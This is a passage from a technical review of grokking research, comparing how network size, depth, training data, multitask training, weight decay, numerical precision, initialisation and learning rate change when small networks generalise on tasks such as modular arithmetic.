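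They then trained networks on larger primes to check. At 193, 197 and 199, no network size they tried showed a delay in all ten runs. At 173, 181 and 191, five combinations of prime and network size still did, so the calculated limit is only approximate. Some runs beyond the limit were still delayed. At p = 197, eight out of ten runs with a width of 316 lagged by one or two epochs.

Song and Ye also brought back the consistent delay at p = 197 by training on less of the table. The delay reappeared at about 760,000 weights with 40 per cent of the table and at about 107,000 weights with 25 per cent. This fits their account, since a smaller training set is quicker to memorise.

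### A much weaker effect of width

*Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (Kataria, 2026) found that size made far less difference. The networks were multilayer perceptrons, which pass their input through successive layers of units and, unlike Transformers, have no attention mechanism. They had two hidden layers, each 128, 256 or 512 units wide, and roughly 100,000 to 960,000 weights.

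Kataria trained them on addition modulo 113 and division modulo 97, with four training fractions, four learning rates and four strengths of weight decay. That makes 384 configurations, each with one random seed. Of these, 28 became unstable and failed to finish, and 297 of the remaining 356 reached 95 per cent test accuracy within 150,000 steps. Across those 297 runs, the time to generalise followed

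T ∝ H^(−0.27) D^(−2.04) η^(−0.50) λ^(−0.64)

where H is the width, D the training fraction, η the learning rate and λ the strength of weight decay.

| Quantity doubled | Exponent | Time to generalise is divided by |
|---|---|---|
| Width | −0.27 ± 0.10 | 1.2 |
| Training fraction | −2.04 ± 0.12 | 4.1 |
| Learning rate | −0.50 ± 0.04 | 1.4 |
| Weight decay | −0.64 ± 0.05 | 1.6 |

Doubling the width reduces the number of steps by only about a sixth. Each step takes nearly four times as much computation, because most of the weights connect one layer of H units to another. Total computation therefore grows as H^1.73, so each doubling multiplies it by about 3.3. A wider network is worth training on this task only if the number of steps matters more than the computation each step takes.

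Kataria also derives a rule for how much of a larger computing budget should go into extra width. The rule only rearranges the formula for the compute needed, and that formula implies that the narrowest network that generalises needs the least compute.

The width exponent is the least certain of the four because it rests on only three widths. Within two standard errors, doubling the width could divide the number of steps by between 1.05 and 1.4. Even at the upper end, the wider network would need far more computation. The exponent also depends somewhat on the test accuracy required. It shrank in magnitude to −0.19 when Kataria required 99 per cent instead of 95.

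Using one seed per configuration adds some noise. Kataria repeated ten configurations with five seeds each, and the standard deviation was typically 8 per cent of the mean. But in one of the fastest configurations it was 68 per cent, and one of the five runs did not generalise.

Kataria's results show that weak weight decay makes generalisation later and less dependable, but not that it rules generalisation out. The paper describes a sharp boundary at a weight decay of about 1, below which generalisation is "structurally suppressed". Nearly all runs at or above that boundary generalised, but so did up to 60 per cent of those at a decay of 0.1. The runs that failed had not generalised within 150,000 steps, and some might have done so with longer training.

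### Why the estimates differ

Song and Ye's exponent of −1.11 applies to the number of weights and Kataria's −0.27 applies to width, so the two can't be compared directly. Putting them on the same scale makes the disagreement larger. In Song and Ye's networks at p = 113, going from a width of 64 to 128 multiplies the number of weights by 3.8. This divides the time to generalise by 4.4 under their formula, but only by 1.2 under Kataria's. In terms of the number of weights, Kataria's exponent would be only about −0.15.

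The two results probably differ in large part because they cover different ranges of network size. Song and Ye's fit covers networks with up to about 400,000 weights, including some barely large enough to learn the task. Extra capacity is likely to help such networks a great deal. Most of Kataria's networks are comfortably large enough, so they have less to gain.

Some of Song and Ye's own measurements support this. They trained four networks on division modulo 113, with widths of 64, 128, 256 and 512 (about 146,000 to 8.5 million weights). The time to generalise fell only as width^(−0.12), an even weaker effect than Kataria's. They ran each width only once and the times did not fall steadily, so this is suggestive at best. It does show that a Transformer can respond to width as weakly as a multilayer perceptron.

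The architecture may matter too. Song and Ye also studied a simple two-layer network, without attention, that learned subtraction modulo 97. Doubling its width changed the time to generalise by a factor of only about 1.05 to 1.07. The factor was about 1.2 in a version that kept the scale of its internal signals fixed, as their Transformers partly do.

A third difference is the batch size. Kataria's networks used the whole training set for every update, while Song and Ye's used batches of 512 examples, which makes the updates noisier. In separate runs, Song and Ye used the whole training set for each update. Their estimate of γ fell from about 17.6 to 7.2, and memorisation time depended much less on the size of the network. They made this comparison only for memorisation, so the effect of batch size on generalisation is still a guess.

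Finally, Song and Ye held the learning rate and weight decay fixed in their main experiments, whereas Kataria's exponent is an average over 16 combinations of the two. A fixed learning rate may suit some widths better than others, which may explain part of the apparent effect of size.

The two studies found effects in the same direction, but their results do not support a single exponent for networks in general. Both trained every network from random weights on one kind of task. Among the pre-trained image networks that Huber and colleagues tested, size did not predict the generalisation lag.

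### Depth and architecture

Adding layers also makes a network larger. In *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking*, Manir and Rupa (2026) trained multilayer perceptrons with two, four and eight layers on 20 per cent of the addition table modulo 97, for up to 400,000 steps.

| Layers | Width | Runs that generalised | Mean delay in those runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 256 | 4 of 5 | 72,000 steps |
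| 4 | 256 | 0 of 5 | None generalised |
| 8, with residual connections | 512 | 3 of 5 | 33,000 steps |

Residual connections add a layer's input to its output, so signals can bypass layers that are not yet useful. Manir and Rupa conclude that depth prevents grokking unless something stabilises training. But the eight-layer networks were also twice as wide, rescaled their internal signals and had a limit on the size of each update, so the comparison cannot show which of these changes helped. The averages are also unreliable. Among the two-layer networks, one delay of 210,000 steps accounts for most of the mean, while three others were between 20,000 and 32,000 steps.

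Manir and Rupa's other experiments suggest that the four-layer networks failed to generalise because of the training settings. The networks never reached 99 per cent accuracy even on their training set, so they did not reach the stage at which grokking begins. When Manir and Rupa doubled the width, tripled the learning rate and cut the weight decay to a quarter, all five four-layer networks generalised, with a mean delay of 45,600 steps. Even under the original settings, some four-layer networks generalised when they used a different rule for turning each unit's total into its output.

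Song and Ye tried to isolate the effect of depth by comparing Transformers with two to ten layers but similar numbers of weights. They could identify both the onset of grokking and the crossing point in only two of 25 cases. There is still no good estimate of how depth alone affects the time to generalise.

Manir and Rupa also compared a one-layer Transformer with a four-layer perceptron, both 512 units wide. With each architecture's usual settings, the mean delay was 50,800 steps for the Transformer and 45,600 for the perceptron. After they tuned weight decay separately for each, the perceptron's delay fell to 26,800 steps, while the Transformer's stayed at 50,800, 1.9 times as long. The Transformer has nearly three times as many weights, so here the larger network was slower to generalise.

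The two networks also used different optimisers, and the Transformer's delays varied far more from run to run. On modular multiplication, the Transformer's mean delay was 1.4 times the perceptron's, but a Transformer also had the shortest delay of the ten runs.

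## Does more training data bring generalisation forward?

In Kataria's runs on modular arithmetic, extra training data reduced the number of training steps needed to generalise far more than extra width did. Extra data helps most when a network has barely enough examples to generalise. Beyond that point the benefit levels off, and on some tasks a network with more data needs more steps.

### The steep fall above the critical dataset size

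The critical dataset size is the smallest training set from which a given network generalises within the training budget. Power and colleagues measured how long generalisation takes just above this size. Each example gave the network symbols for two rearrangements of five objects, and the network had to work out which single rearrangement has the same effect as the two in succession. Five objects can be arranged in 120 ways, so there are 120 × 120 = 14,400 possible examples. For each training fraction, they recorded the median time to reach 99 per cent test accuracy over seven random seeds, with a limit of 500,000 steps.

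When the training data covered between 25 and 30 per cent of the table, removing one percentage point (144 entries) lengthened the median time to generalise by 40 to 50 per cent. If these increases compound, cutting the data from 30 to 25 per cent multiplies the time by between 1.4⁵ ≈ 5.4 and 1.5⁵ ≈ 7.6. Kataria's formula gives a factor of only 1.45 for the same cut, because it is a power law and has no threshold near which the time rises sharply.

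The time to fit the training set stayed between 1,000 and 10,000 steps and tended to fall slightly with less data. The generalisation delay therefore grew mainly because generalisation came later.

The critical size depends on the task. Power and colleagues found that operations in which the order of the inputs doesn't matter, such as x + y, tended to need less data than similar operations in which it does, such as x − y. They suspect this is partly because a Transformer can easily learn to ignore order. In *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile*, which used networks with about 12,000 weights, the share of runs that generalised jumped from none to all as the training fraction grew. The fraction at which this happened depended on the modulus, and it was the same for two tasks modulo 10 with different formulas.

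Nobody has fully explained why the time to generalise rises so steeply as the training set shrinks. Power and colleagues describe the increase as exponential, while Varma and colleagues call it faster than exponential and list its cause as an open question. Work on embeddings by Liu, Kitouni and colleagues suggests part of an answer, since halving the training set leaves only about a quarter as many pairs of examples with the same answer to shape the embeddings.

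Adding training data lets a network generalise in fewer steps, which saves computation, but it doesn't make the network more sample-efficient. A network that generalises from 3,600 entries of the rearrangement table will do so several times sooner with 4,320, but the extra 720 entries don't reduce the number it needs. Improving sample efficiency would require changing the network or its training so that the critical size falls.

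### Losing the rule, and learning it only in part

Varma and colleagues define the critical size differently, as the number of examples at which the memorising and generalising circuits are equally efficient. This definition doesn't depend on a training budget. Below the critical size, weight decay favours memorised answers however long training continues. They estimate that the critical size is well below the smallest dataset from which anyone had seen a network grok, because networks trained on datasets near that size take impractically long to generalise.

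Their theory implies that a network can lose a rule it has already learned. To test this, they trained a one-layer Transformer on the complete table for addition modulo 113, then continued training it on only part of the table. If that part was large enough, the network kept its high accuracy on the other entries. If it was smaller than a fairly sharp threshold, accuracy on the other entries fell almost to zero. The threshold was nearly the same for every strength of weight decay they tried, as the theory predicts. They found similar results on other tasks.

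The network forgot addition in the second stage of training because too few examples remained for the addition circuit to fit them with a smaller weight norm than a lookup table. Varma and colleagues call this "ungrokking". It differs from the forgetting that often happens when a neural network trains on a new task, because every remaining example was still consistent with addition.

They also expected that a network trained from scratch near the critical size might learn a mixture of the two circuits and generalise only partly. They trained 200 networks on 1,500 to 2,050 sums, or 12 to 16 per cent of the table. At least six finished with clearly intermediate test accuracy, including one at 83 per cent. Many others stayed at intermediate accuracy for millions of epochs before generalising fully.

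The evidence for this second prediction is weaker. Partial generalisation was rare, and the theory allows it but doesn't require it. Varma and colleagues guess that many of the partly successful networks would have generalised fully with more training. The experiment shows that partial generalisation can last for a very long time, but not that it is permanent.

### A task with an ideal amount of data

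Once a network has enough data to generalise, adding more can make it generalise more slowly. *Slower Generalization, Faster Memorization* (Lee and No, 2026) reports this effect when the task is to fill in the table of scores that the Needleman–Wunsch method (1970) uses to line up two biological sequences.

The input is two strings of five letters, each A, C, G or T, and the output is a 6 × 6 table. The top row and left-hand column always contain 0, −5, −10 and so on. Every other entry follows from three of its neighbours:

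M(i, j) = max[M(i−1, j−1) + s, M(i−1, j) − 5, M(i, j−1) − 5]

Here s is 5 if letter i of one string matches letter j of the other, and −4 if it doesn't. If both strings begin with A, the first entry to fill in is the largest of 0 + 5, −5 − 5 and −5 − 5, which is 5. An answer counts as correct only if all 36 entries are right.

So and colleagues trained Transformers on between 200 and 100,000 of the 1,048,576 possible pairs of strings, for up to 50,000 steps of 160 examples each. With very small training sets, the networks fitted their examples but test accuracy stayed low. The networks reached high test accuracy in the fewest steps at an intermediate dataset size, and needed more steps with larger sets. With the largest sets, training and test accuracy rose almost together, so there was hardly any generalisation delay even though generalising took longer.

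Around the dataset size at which the networks first began to generalise, adding examples did let them fit the whole training set in fewer steps, even though the set was larger. A partly learned rule can fit many training examples at once, which leaves fewer to memorise.

In three-digit multiplication, by contrast, networks generalised sooner as the training set grew from 500 to 500,000 examples, until the time they needed levelled off, with no marked slowdown. The slowdown did appear when networks multiplied four-digit numbers and had to write out the intermediate products before the final answer. The required output therefore seems to affect whether the slowdown occurs, although the numbers were also longer.

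The slowdown on alignment tables persisted in larger and smaller networks and with other batch sizes and strengths of weight decay, but it appears only when training time is measured in steps. With 160 examples per step, an epoch (one pass through the training set) takes about six steps on 1,000 examples and 625 on 100,000. Larger training sets needed fewer epochs, as one would expect. The averages also leave out runs that never reached the required accuracy, which can make generalisation look faster than it is at dataset sizes where few runs succeed.

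### Memorising and learning the rule at the same time

To separate memorisation from rule learning, So and colleagues attached four random bits to the end of each table. They chose the bits once for each example and kept them fixed, so a network could learn them only by memorising. Accuracy on these bits gave a rough measure of how fast the network was memorising.

With few examples, training accuracy on tables and suffixes rose at about the same pace while test accuracy stayed low, as one would expect if the network was memorising both. With more examples, the network learned the 36-entry tables before the four-bit suffixes. Early in training, the three accuracies roughly followed

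training accuracy on tables ≈ test accuracy on tables + training accuracy on suffixes

For example, if a network had memorised the suffixes of 20 per cent of its examples and got 30 per cent of the test tables right, it would get about half of its training tables right. This relation suggests that the network begins to learn the rule while it is still memorising, unlike the network in the original grokking experiment, which memorised all its training examples first. But the relation breaks down later in training, and the suffixes are a different target from the tables, so the sum only roughly separates memorisation from learning the rule.

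The suffixes also took longer to memorise as the training set grew. If networks must memorise some examples before they learn the complete rule, a larger set gives them more to memorise. This may help explain the slowdown, but it doesn't explain why direct multiplication shows no such slowdown.

### Accidental clues in small samples

So and colleagues then compared rules that differ in difficulty but share the same input and output format. They used elementary cellular automata, in which a row of cells, each 0 or 1, changes step by step. A cell's next value depends only on its current value and those of its two neighbours. Given a row of 20 cells with its ends joined, the network had to produce the next eight rows.

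Under Rule 90, a cell becomes 1 if exactly one of its two neighbours is 1. Knowing only the left neighbour doesn't help predict the result, because it also depends on the right one, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1. Under Rule 150, a cell becomes 1 if an odd number of the three cells (itself and its two neighbours) are 1, so even knowing two of them doesn't help. Rule 110 produces a 1 in five of the eight possible cases, so always guessing 1 beats chance, and knowing one cell gives a little more information.

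To put numbers on these clues, they calculated how much of the uncertainty about a cell's next value disappears for an ideal guesser who may look at no more than k of the three cells:

G_k = 1 − H_k

H_k is the smallest uncertainty, in bits, that can remain. A fair coin toss has an uncertainty of 1 bit.

| Rule | No cells | One cell | Two cells | Three cells | Effect of more data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
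| 110 | 0.046 | 0.094 | 0.750 | 1 | Faster, then level |
| 90 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | Generalises, then slows down |
| 150 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | Rarely generalises |

The networks learned Rule 110 more easily than Rule 90, even though Rule 110 depends on all three cells and Rule 90 on only two. A weak clue from a single input seems to help training more than a perfect one that requires combining two.

The zeros for Rule 90 are exact only when every row is equally likely, but a real training set contains chance imbalances. In 100 fair coin tosses, the share of heads is typically about five percentage points away from half, and in 10,000 tosses about half a point. Small training sets for Rule 90 similarly contain accidental links between single cells and the answer, which weaken as the set grows. One hypothesis, from So and colleagues, is that these links help a network start learning, which would explain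 why larger sets take longer.

The researchers tested the idea by adding clues deliberately. They trained one group of networks only on starting rows with 13 to 15 ones among the 20 cells. In a row with 14 ones, guessing the opposite of the left neighbour's value is correct 70 per cent of the time, because the guess is correct whenever the right neighbour is 1. With large training sets, these networks needed substantially fewer steps to reach 98 per cent accuracy on unbiased rows. This shortcut fails on unbiased rows, so the networks had learned Rule 90 itself.

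A second test removed the accidental clues by pairing each starting row in the training set with its opposite, in which every cell is flipped. Under Rule 90, both rows produce the same next row, so no single cell gives a clue to the first change. With 2,000 examples, networks took longer on average to fit this balanced set than a random set with the same answers. However, the test measured how fast networks fitted their training data, not how fast they generalised, and balancing the rows also changed other features of the data. The explanation remains unproven for the alignment tables, the task that first showed the slowdown, because So and colleagues have not measured comparable clues there.

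### Repeating a small set

*Less Data, Faster Training* (Liu, Goel and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar advantage for small datasets but explains it differently. In one task, the input is 20 numbers, each 1 or −1, and the answer is the product of six of them, with nothing in the input to indicate which six. When every step used the whole training set, a network trained on 16,384 examples learned the task in 1,500 steps, while one trained on all 1,048,576 possible examples needed more than 2,000. Each step on the smaller set also processed 64 times fewer examples, so training took roughly a hundred times less computation.

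The small training set kept its advantage when Liu and colleagues adjusted it so that each input was 1 as often as −1, both overall and for each answer, so single-input clues can't account for the result. They attribute the advantage to the balance between the network's layers. The first layer learns faster when the weights after it are larger, and those weights start out small. The examples' effects on the later weights almost cancel out in a large dataset, but in a random sample of N examples they leave a remainder of about 1/√N, which makes the later weights grow and so speeds up the first layer.

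If that is right, the answers in the small set needn't be correct. Liu and colleagues trained networks briefly on a small set with random answers, then switched to a large set with correct ones. This sped up learning about as much as starting with correct answers did, and it also helped Transformers on modular addition. The advantage shrank, and in some cases vanished, when they chose suitable starting weight sizes or learning rates for each layer. A small dataset can therefore make up for poorly balanced training settings.

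The two explanations both rely on chance irregularities that become weaker in larger samples, and both may be partly right. Clues in single inputs may matter more in Rule 90, which is a much simpler task. The effect doesn't appear in linear regression, which fits a straight-line relationship. Liu and colleagues doubt that it would be visible in ordinary web text, though it might appear in more structured tasks such as formal reasoning.

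Repeating training examples can determine whether a network learns at all. In *Emergent properties with repeated examples*, Charton and Kempe (2024) trained Transformers with 35 million weights to multiply two numbers up to a million and give the result modulo 67. Every network processed 600 million examples in total, but the number of distinct examples varied.

| Distinct examples | Average uses of each | Mean test accuracy | Networks reaching 99% |
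|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 60 | 4.4% | 0 of 5 |
| 25 million | 24 | 40.4% | 6 of 25 |
| 50 million | 12 | 59.5% | 7 of 25 |
| 100 million | 6 | 5.4% | 0 of 30 |
| Unlimited | About 1 | 3.0% | 0 of 30 |

A network that always answers 0 scores about 3 per cent. After the training budget was tripled to 2 billion examples, 5 of 19 networks trained on 100 million distinct examples learned the task, but still none of those trained on unlimited fresh data did.

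Charton and Kempe also trained networks on a mixture of repeated and new examples. They drew a quarter of the training examples from a fixed random set of 2.5 million and generated the rest afresh. With the same total of 600 million training examples, 58 per cent of the networks reached 99 per cent accuracy. When the task was finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers, a similar mixture raised the number of divisors that networks handled correctly from 25 to 67 out of 100. Choosing the repeated examples carefully worked little or no better than choosing them at random, so the benefit seems to come from repetition itself.

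These networks did not grok. For a fixed amount of computation, they did best when trained repeatedly on fewer distinct examples. But they still needed tens of millions of examples, and those trained on 10 million or fewer overfitted. Repetition makes better use of a large dataset, but a network still needs far more than the handful of examples from which a person might guess a rule.

### Training on several tasks at once

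Extra data can also come from related tasks. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) found that in modular arithmetic, the effect depends on which tasks are combined. A network could learn addition, subtraction or multiplication separately from 30 per cent of the operation's table. When a network trained on all three together, 30 per cent of each table was not enough. The operations require different arrangements of the numbers, which may interfere with each other.

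More closely related tasks did help. When trained on a² + ab + b² alone, the network needed 80 per cent of the task's table to generalise. Training on 30 per cent of that table, along with 30 per cent of each of the tables for a² + b² and (a + b)², helped it generalise on the same task. This took fewer examples of the hard task but slightly more examples in total, equivalent to 90 per cent of one table. Training on (a + b)³ and a³ + ab together improved accuracy on the harder task, but accuracy levelled off below 100 per cent.

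There is little direct evidence on whether more training data makes networks generalise sooner. In *Spectral Edge Dynamics Reveal Functional Modes of Learning* (2026), networks that learned a single operation modulo 97 generalised within 5,000 steps, whereas a network that learned three such operations generalised on them at steps 17,900, 24,800 and 30,500. Other settings may have differed between the runs. *The Geometry of Multi-Task Grokking* (2026) also reports that networks trained on several tasks at once generalise on them one after another.

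An unreviewed project page, *Grokking: Shortening the Delay*, claims an 18-fold speed-up for division when a network learns all four basic operations together. That figure compares shares of two training runs, and the joint run was four times as long. In steps, the picture is more modest:

| Operation | Steps to generalise alone | Steps when trained with the other three |
|---|---|---|
| Division | 334,000 | 75,750 |
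| Subtraction | About 148,000 | 124,650 |
| Multiplication | About 64,000 | 68,250 |
| Addition | About 56,000 | 104,150 |

The approximate figures assume that every single-task run was as long as the one for division. On that assumption, division generalised 4.4 times sooner, but addition took nearly twice as long. Pairing division with only multiplication worked best, while pairing it with addition or subtraction made it slower than training on division alone. Multiplication and division have the same underlying structure, so this fits the finding that only closely related tasks help.

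A network can also learn the tasks in sequence, which reduces the number of examples it needs for the new task only if the earlier learning suits that task. In the 2024 study of modular polynomials, a network given fixed embeddings from one that had already learned addition generalised on 2a + b from 30 per cent of the table, compared with 50 per cent for a network trained from scratch. But no network with parts taken from an earlier task learned a³ + ab, which a network trained from scratch could learn from 90 per cent of its table.

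## How much do regularisation and the training method shorten the delay?

Stronger weight decay shortens the generalisation delay roughly in proportion, until it becomes so strong that the network cannot learn. Papers on newer training methods claim speed-ups of ten to a hundred times, but the largest figures come from comparisons with networks that had no weight decay. The gains are much smaller when the comparison networks have suitable weight decay.

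### The timescale of weight decay

With learning rate η and decay strength λ, a weight that the loss no longer supports shrinks by the same factor at every step. After t steps, the fraction of it that remains is

(1 − ηλ)ᵗ ≈ e^(−ηλt)

At η = 0.001 and λ = 1, such a weight halves in about 690 steps and falls to 0.42 of its original size in about 870. At λ = 0.1, the fall to 0.42 takes about 8,700 steps. The rate of shrinkage depends only on the product of η and λ, so doubling the learning rate speeds it up as much as doubling the decay.

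Many training methods also use momentum, which carries over a share μ of each update into the next one. Kim (2026), in *Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock*, derives a timescale for linear models with weak decay:

delay ∝ (1 − μ) / (ηλ)

With a momentum coefficient of μ = 0.9, a common choice, weights shrink ten times faster than without momentum. Kim found that the delay in modular addition followed the same scaling.

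These formulas are idealisations, because minimising the loss counteracts the decay of many of the weights that store memorised answers. Manir and Rupa trained a Transformer with η = 0.001 and λ = 1, and by the time it generalised, its typical weight had shrunk to a fifth of its starting size. Decay alone would have shrunk it that much in about 1,600 steps, but the delay was 58,000 steps.

They also trained two multilayer perceptrons that differed only in their activation function, the rule for turning each unit's total input into its output. Both generalised when their weights had shrunk to about a ninth of their starting size. With the learning rate and weight decay they shared, Kim's formula predicts that this shrinkage takes about 15,000 steps, but the actual delays were 54,000 and 180,000 steps. The formula predicts how the delay changes with the settings much better than it predicts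 the length of the delay.

### Stronger decay, up to a limit

Manir and Rupa varied the decay for a four-layer perceptron, with three runs at each strength:

| Weight decay λ | Runs that generalised | Mean delay in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 0 of 3 | None generalised |
| 0.00005 | 1 of 3 | 388,000 steps |
| 0.0001 | 3 of 3 | 220,000 steps |
| 0.0005 | 3 of 3 | 45,333 steps |
| 0.001 | 3 of 3 | 25,333 steps |
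| 0.002 | 0 of 3 | Training set not fitted |
| 0.005 | 0 of 3 | Training set not fitted |

Raising the weight decay from 0.0001 to 0.001, the best setting, shortened the delay by a factor of 8.7. At 0.002, the network failed to fit even its training examples within 60,000 steps.

Other experiments also found that the delay is close to inversely proportional to the weight decay. *Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026) has the most careful measurement, with twelve runs per setting, and gives a delay proportional to λ^(−1.02) for one-layer Transformers. *First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay* (2026) reports an exponent of −1.26 ± 0.21. Kataria's exponent of −0.64 implies a weaker dependence, perhaps partly because it describes the total time to generalise, including the time taken to fit the training set. Nanda and colleagues also report that stronger decay speeds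 up grokking, but the times they list rise with the decay, so their figures cannot be used to measure the effect.

The delay changed less regularly with λ in Manir and Rupa's Transformer. The model never generalised at λ = 0.01, and its mean delay was 202,667 steps at λ = 0.1. From 0.5 to 5, the mean delay rose and fell between 24,000 and 65,333 steps. The delay was shortest at λ = 5, but in a repeat with five runs that setting did no better than λ = 1.

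They conclude that the Transformer needs decay 5,000 times stronger than the perceptron does. The difference is far smaller, a factor of about 17, when we compare how much the weights shrink per step. At λ = 5, the Transformer's weights lose 0.5 per cent per step. The perceptron had a learning rate 30 times higher and momentum of 0.9, so by Kim's formula its weights lose about 0.03 per cent per step at λ = 0.001. To compare values of λ, we therefore also need to know the learning rate and the optimiser, the procedure that turns gradients into weight updates.

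*Information-Theoretic Progress Measures reveal Grokking is an Emergent Phase Transition* (Clauw, Stramaglia and Marinazzo, 2024) also found an upper limit on useful weight decay. In a two-layer network learning addition modulo 97, raising λ from 0.1 to 2 shortened the delay, while values of 10 and 50 prevented generalisation. At the paper's unusually high learning rate (η = 0.03), a λ of 10 would remove 30 per cent of every weight at each step. A λ of 50 would multiply every weight by 1 − ηλ = −0.5, flipping its sign.

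*NeuralGrok* (Zhou, Fan and colleagues, 2025) found a much lower limit on weight decay. Its small Transformers learned four modular arithmetic tasks with λ = 0.001, but with λ = 0.01 they neither memorised the training examples nor generalised on any of the tasks. The optimiser might explain why so little decay did so much harm, but Zhou and colleagues do not say which one they used. Adam, a popular optimiser, divides each weight's gradient by its recent typical size. If the decay is added to the gradient, Adam can magnify it into a full-sized update once the gradient from the training examples has almost disappeared. AdamW, the variant used in most of the other experiments, avoids this by applying the decay separately.

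### Is weight decay necessary?

Nanda and colleagues saw no grokking in their Transformer without weight decay, whereas the network in the original million-step run generalised without it. Two mathematical models show how both results are possible. In one, only weight decay can end the delay. In the other, the network generalises without weight decay, and adding it lengthens the delay.

Xu, Vardi and Safran (2026), in *To Grok Grokking*, study ridge regression, which fits a weighted sum of m fixed features to n examples while penalising large weights. If there are more features than examples, some combinations of weights don't affect the training answers. Training quickly corrects the combinations that do. The others keep their random starting values, which cause errors on new questions, and only weight decay removes them. The simple shrinkage formula is exact for these combinations.

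Xu and colleagues prove bounds on both stages. Let t₁ be the last step at which the training error is at least ε, and t₂ the first at which the test error is at most ε. For features drawn from a normal distribution and ηλ of at most 0.01,

t₁ ≤ n ln(14mν²/ε) / (2ηκ)

t₂ ≥ ln[(m − n)ν² / (8mε)] / (2.02ηλ)

Here ν² is the variance of the starting weights, and κ is the smallest nonzero eigenvalue of the feature matrix multiplied by its own transpose. It measures how strongly the data constrain the least constrained combination of weights, ignoring combinations the data don't affect.

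In their standard experiment, n = 100, m = 1,000, η = 1, λ = 0.0001, ν² = 1 and ε = 0.01. With κ ≈ 0.47, taken from a large-sample approximation, the first bound is roughly 1,500 steps. The second is 12,000, so the delay is at least about 10,500 steps. Halving λ doubles the second bound and leaves the first unchanged. As λ approaches zero, the delay grows without limit.

Gning and Dohmatob (2026), in *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon*, analyse a model in which a different obstacle delays generalisation. Each example has a label of 1 or −1, one useful input equal to the label times a small number s, and d noise inputs. The model multiplies each noise input by a weight and the useful input by the product of two weights, u and v. The noise inputs partly match the training labels by chance, so the model can quickly score well on its training set by using them. The product uv grows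 slowly when u and v start small, as in the simulation by Varma and colleagues, and the small value of s slows it further.

The quantity c = suv measures how much the model relies on the useful input. It starts at a small value c₀ and must reach some level c_p for the model to achieve the required test accuracy. If γ = d/n is below 1, the time this takes is approximately

T ≈ 1 / [2s(1 − γ)(1 − r)] × ln[ c_p(1 − c₀ − r) / (c₀(1 − r − c_p)) ]

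where r = λ / [s(1 − γ)] is the strength of the decay relative to the signal. T is in units of training time, which is the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate.

One of the settings Gning and Dohmatob simulate has s = 0.01, 400 examples and 360 noise inputs. Reaching 95 per cent test accuracy in this setting requires c_p ≈ 0.83. If c₀ = 0.01, the formula gives about 3,100 units of time without weight decay and 3,900 with λ = 0.0001. Beyond λ ≈ 0.00017, the model never reaches 95 per cent, because decay holds down u and v along with the noise weights. In the simulations, as predicted, the model reached the target without decay but failed at λ = 0.001. With a signal ten times stronger, it also reached the target at λ = 0.001.

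Weight decay has different effects in the two models because different weights delay generalisation. In ridge regression with more features than examples, harmful weights persist because the training data never affect them. In Gning and Dohmatob's model, the examples outnumber the noise inputs, so the training data affect every weight, and the delay comes from a useful weight growing slowly. Both problems may occur in a real network, which could explain why weight decay usually shortens the delay even though some networks eventually generalise without it.

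Neither model learns modular arithmetic, and both are far simpler than a Transformer. Xu and colleagues found that the training settings had similar effects in a two-layer network, but that network only had to output zero for every input. Their proof also requires error-free training answers. They warn that if the answers are noisy, very weak weight decay may prevent generalisation entirely.

### When rounding errors stop training

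Some networks may fail to generalise without weight decay because computer arithmetic has limited precision. The softmax function turns a network's scores into probabilities, and training keeps raising the scores of right answers. If there are 113 possible answers and the right one scores about 22 points above every other, its probability is within about 0.00000003 of 1, and 32-bit arithmetic rounds it to exactly 1. The gradient for that answer's score then becomes zero, so the example no longer raises it.

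*Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (2025) calls this "Softmax Collapse" and argues that gradient descent leads to grokking unless such rounding stops it. Replacing softmax with a function that avoids the problem let networks grok without regularisation. Rescaling the scores did not prevent the collapse. Label smoothing, which trains the network to be slightly less than certain, prevented it, but the network then failed to generalise fully.

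Weight decay limits how large the scores can grow, so it may help partly by keeping training within the range that the computer can represent. *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy* (Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen, 2026) corrects the rounding error directly. The fix speeds up grokking even with weight decay and stops accuracy from collapsing without it. Rounding is unlikely to explain every case, since the ridge regression model needs weight decay even with exact arithmetic.

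*The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (2026) suggests that some reported failures to generalise were only very long delays. Its networks, trained on modular arithmetic, normally generalised as their weight norm fell to a particular value. Holding the norm above that value delayed generalisation but did not prevent it. Across the settings tested, changing the norm altered the time to generalise by a factor of about 19, while changing the learning rate altered it by a factor of about 2. The same pattern appeared in a network with attention, but only partly in a task where the network had to learn which few inputs to multiply together.

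### Starting weights and dropout

Smaller starting weights leave weight decay with less to remove. In the ridge regression example, making the starting weights ten times larger adds about 23,000 steps to the 12,000-step bound on generalising. If they all start at zero, gradient descent without decay reaches the solution that weak decay would eventually approach. The delay grows with the logarithm of their size, as in *Omnigrok*, and the effect can be even weaker in other models. When Xu and colleagues trained only the output layer of a two-layer network, larger starting weights mainly raised the test error during the delay and did little to prolong the delay itself.

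Shrinking every weight does not always help, because the useful ones need to grow. In Gning and Dohmatob's model, the delay gets longer as the starting value of uv gets smaller, again logarithmically. When Clauw and colleagues held their network's weight norm constant and used no decay, it generalised only with weights in a middle range. Starting weights eight times the usual size worked, but the usual size and much larger weights did not. Because the norm stayed constant, this experiment tested the effect of weight size throughout training, not just at the start.

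Dropout can replace weight decay, but there is little evidence that it is faster. Nanda and colleagues found that their Transformer grokked in all three runs when dropout switched off 20 or 50 per cent of certain units, though it seemed to take much longer than with weight decay. A penalty on the absolute size of the weights never produced grokking in their experiments. They suggest that dropout and weight decay both tend to spread a calculation over many units, as in the circuit for modular addition, while the penalty on absolute size concentrates it in a few.

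### Learning rate and optimiser

Both the weight-decay timescale and the ridge regression bounds predict that doubling the learning rate halves the delay, which is an exponent of −1. *First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay* measured an exponent of −1.02. *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) found the same relationship over much of the range of learning rates it tested, but not at very small ones. Kataria's exponent of −0.50 again suggests that the learning rate has a weaker effect on the total time to generalise.

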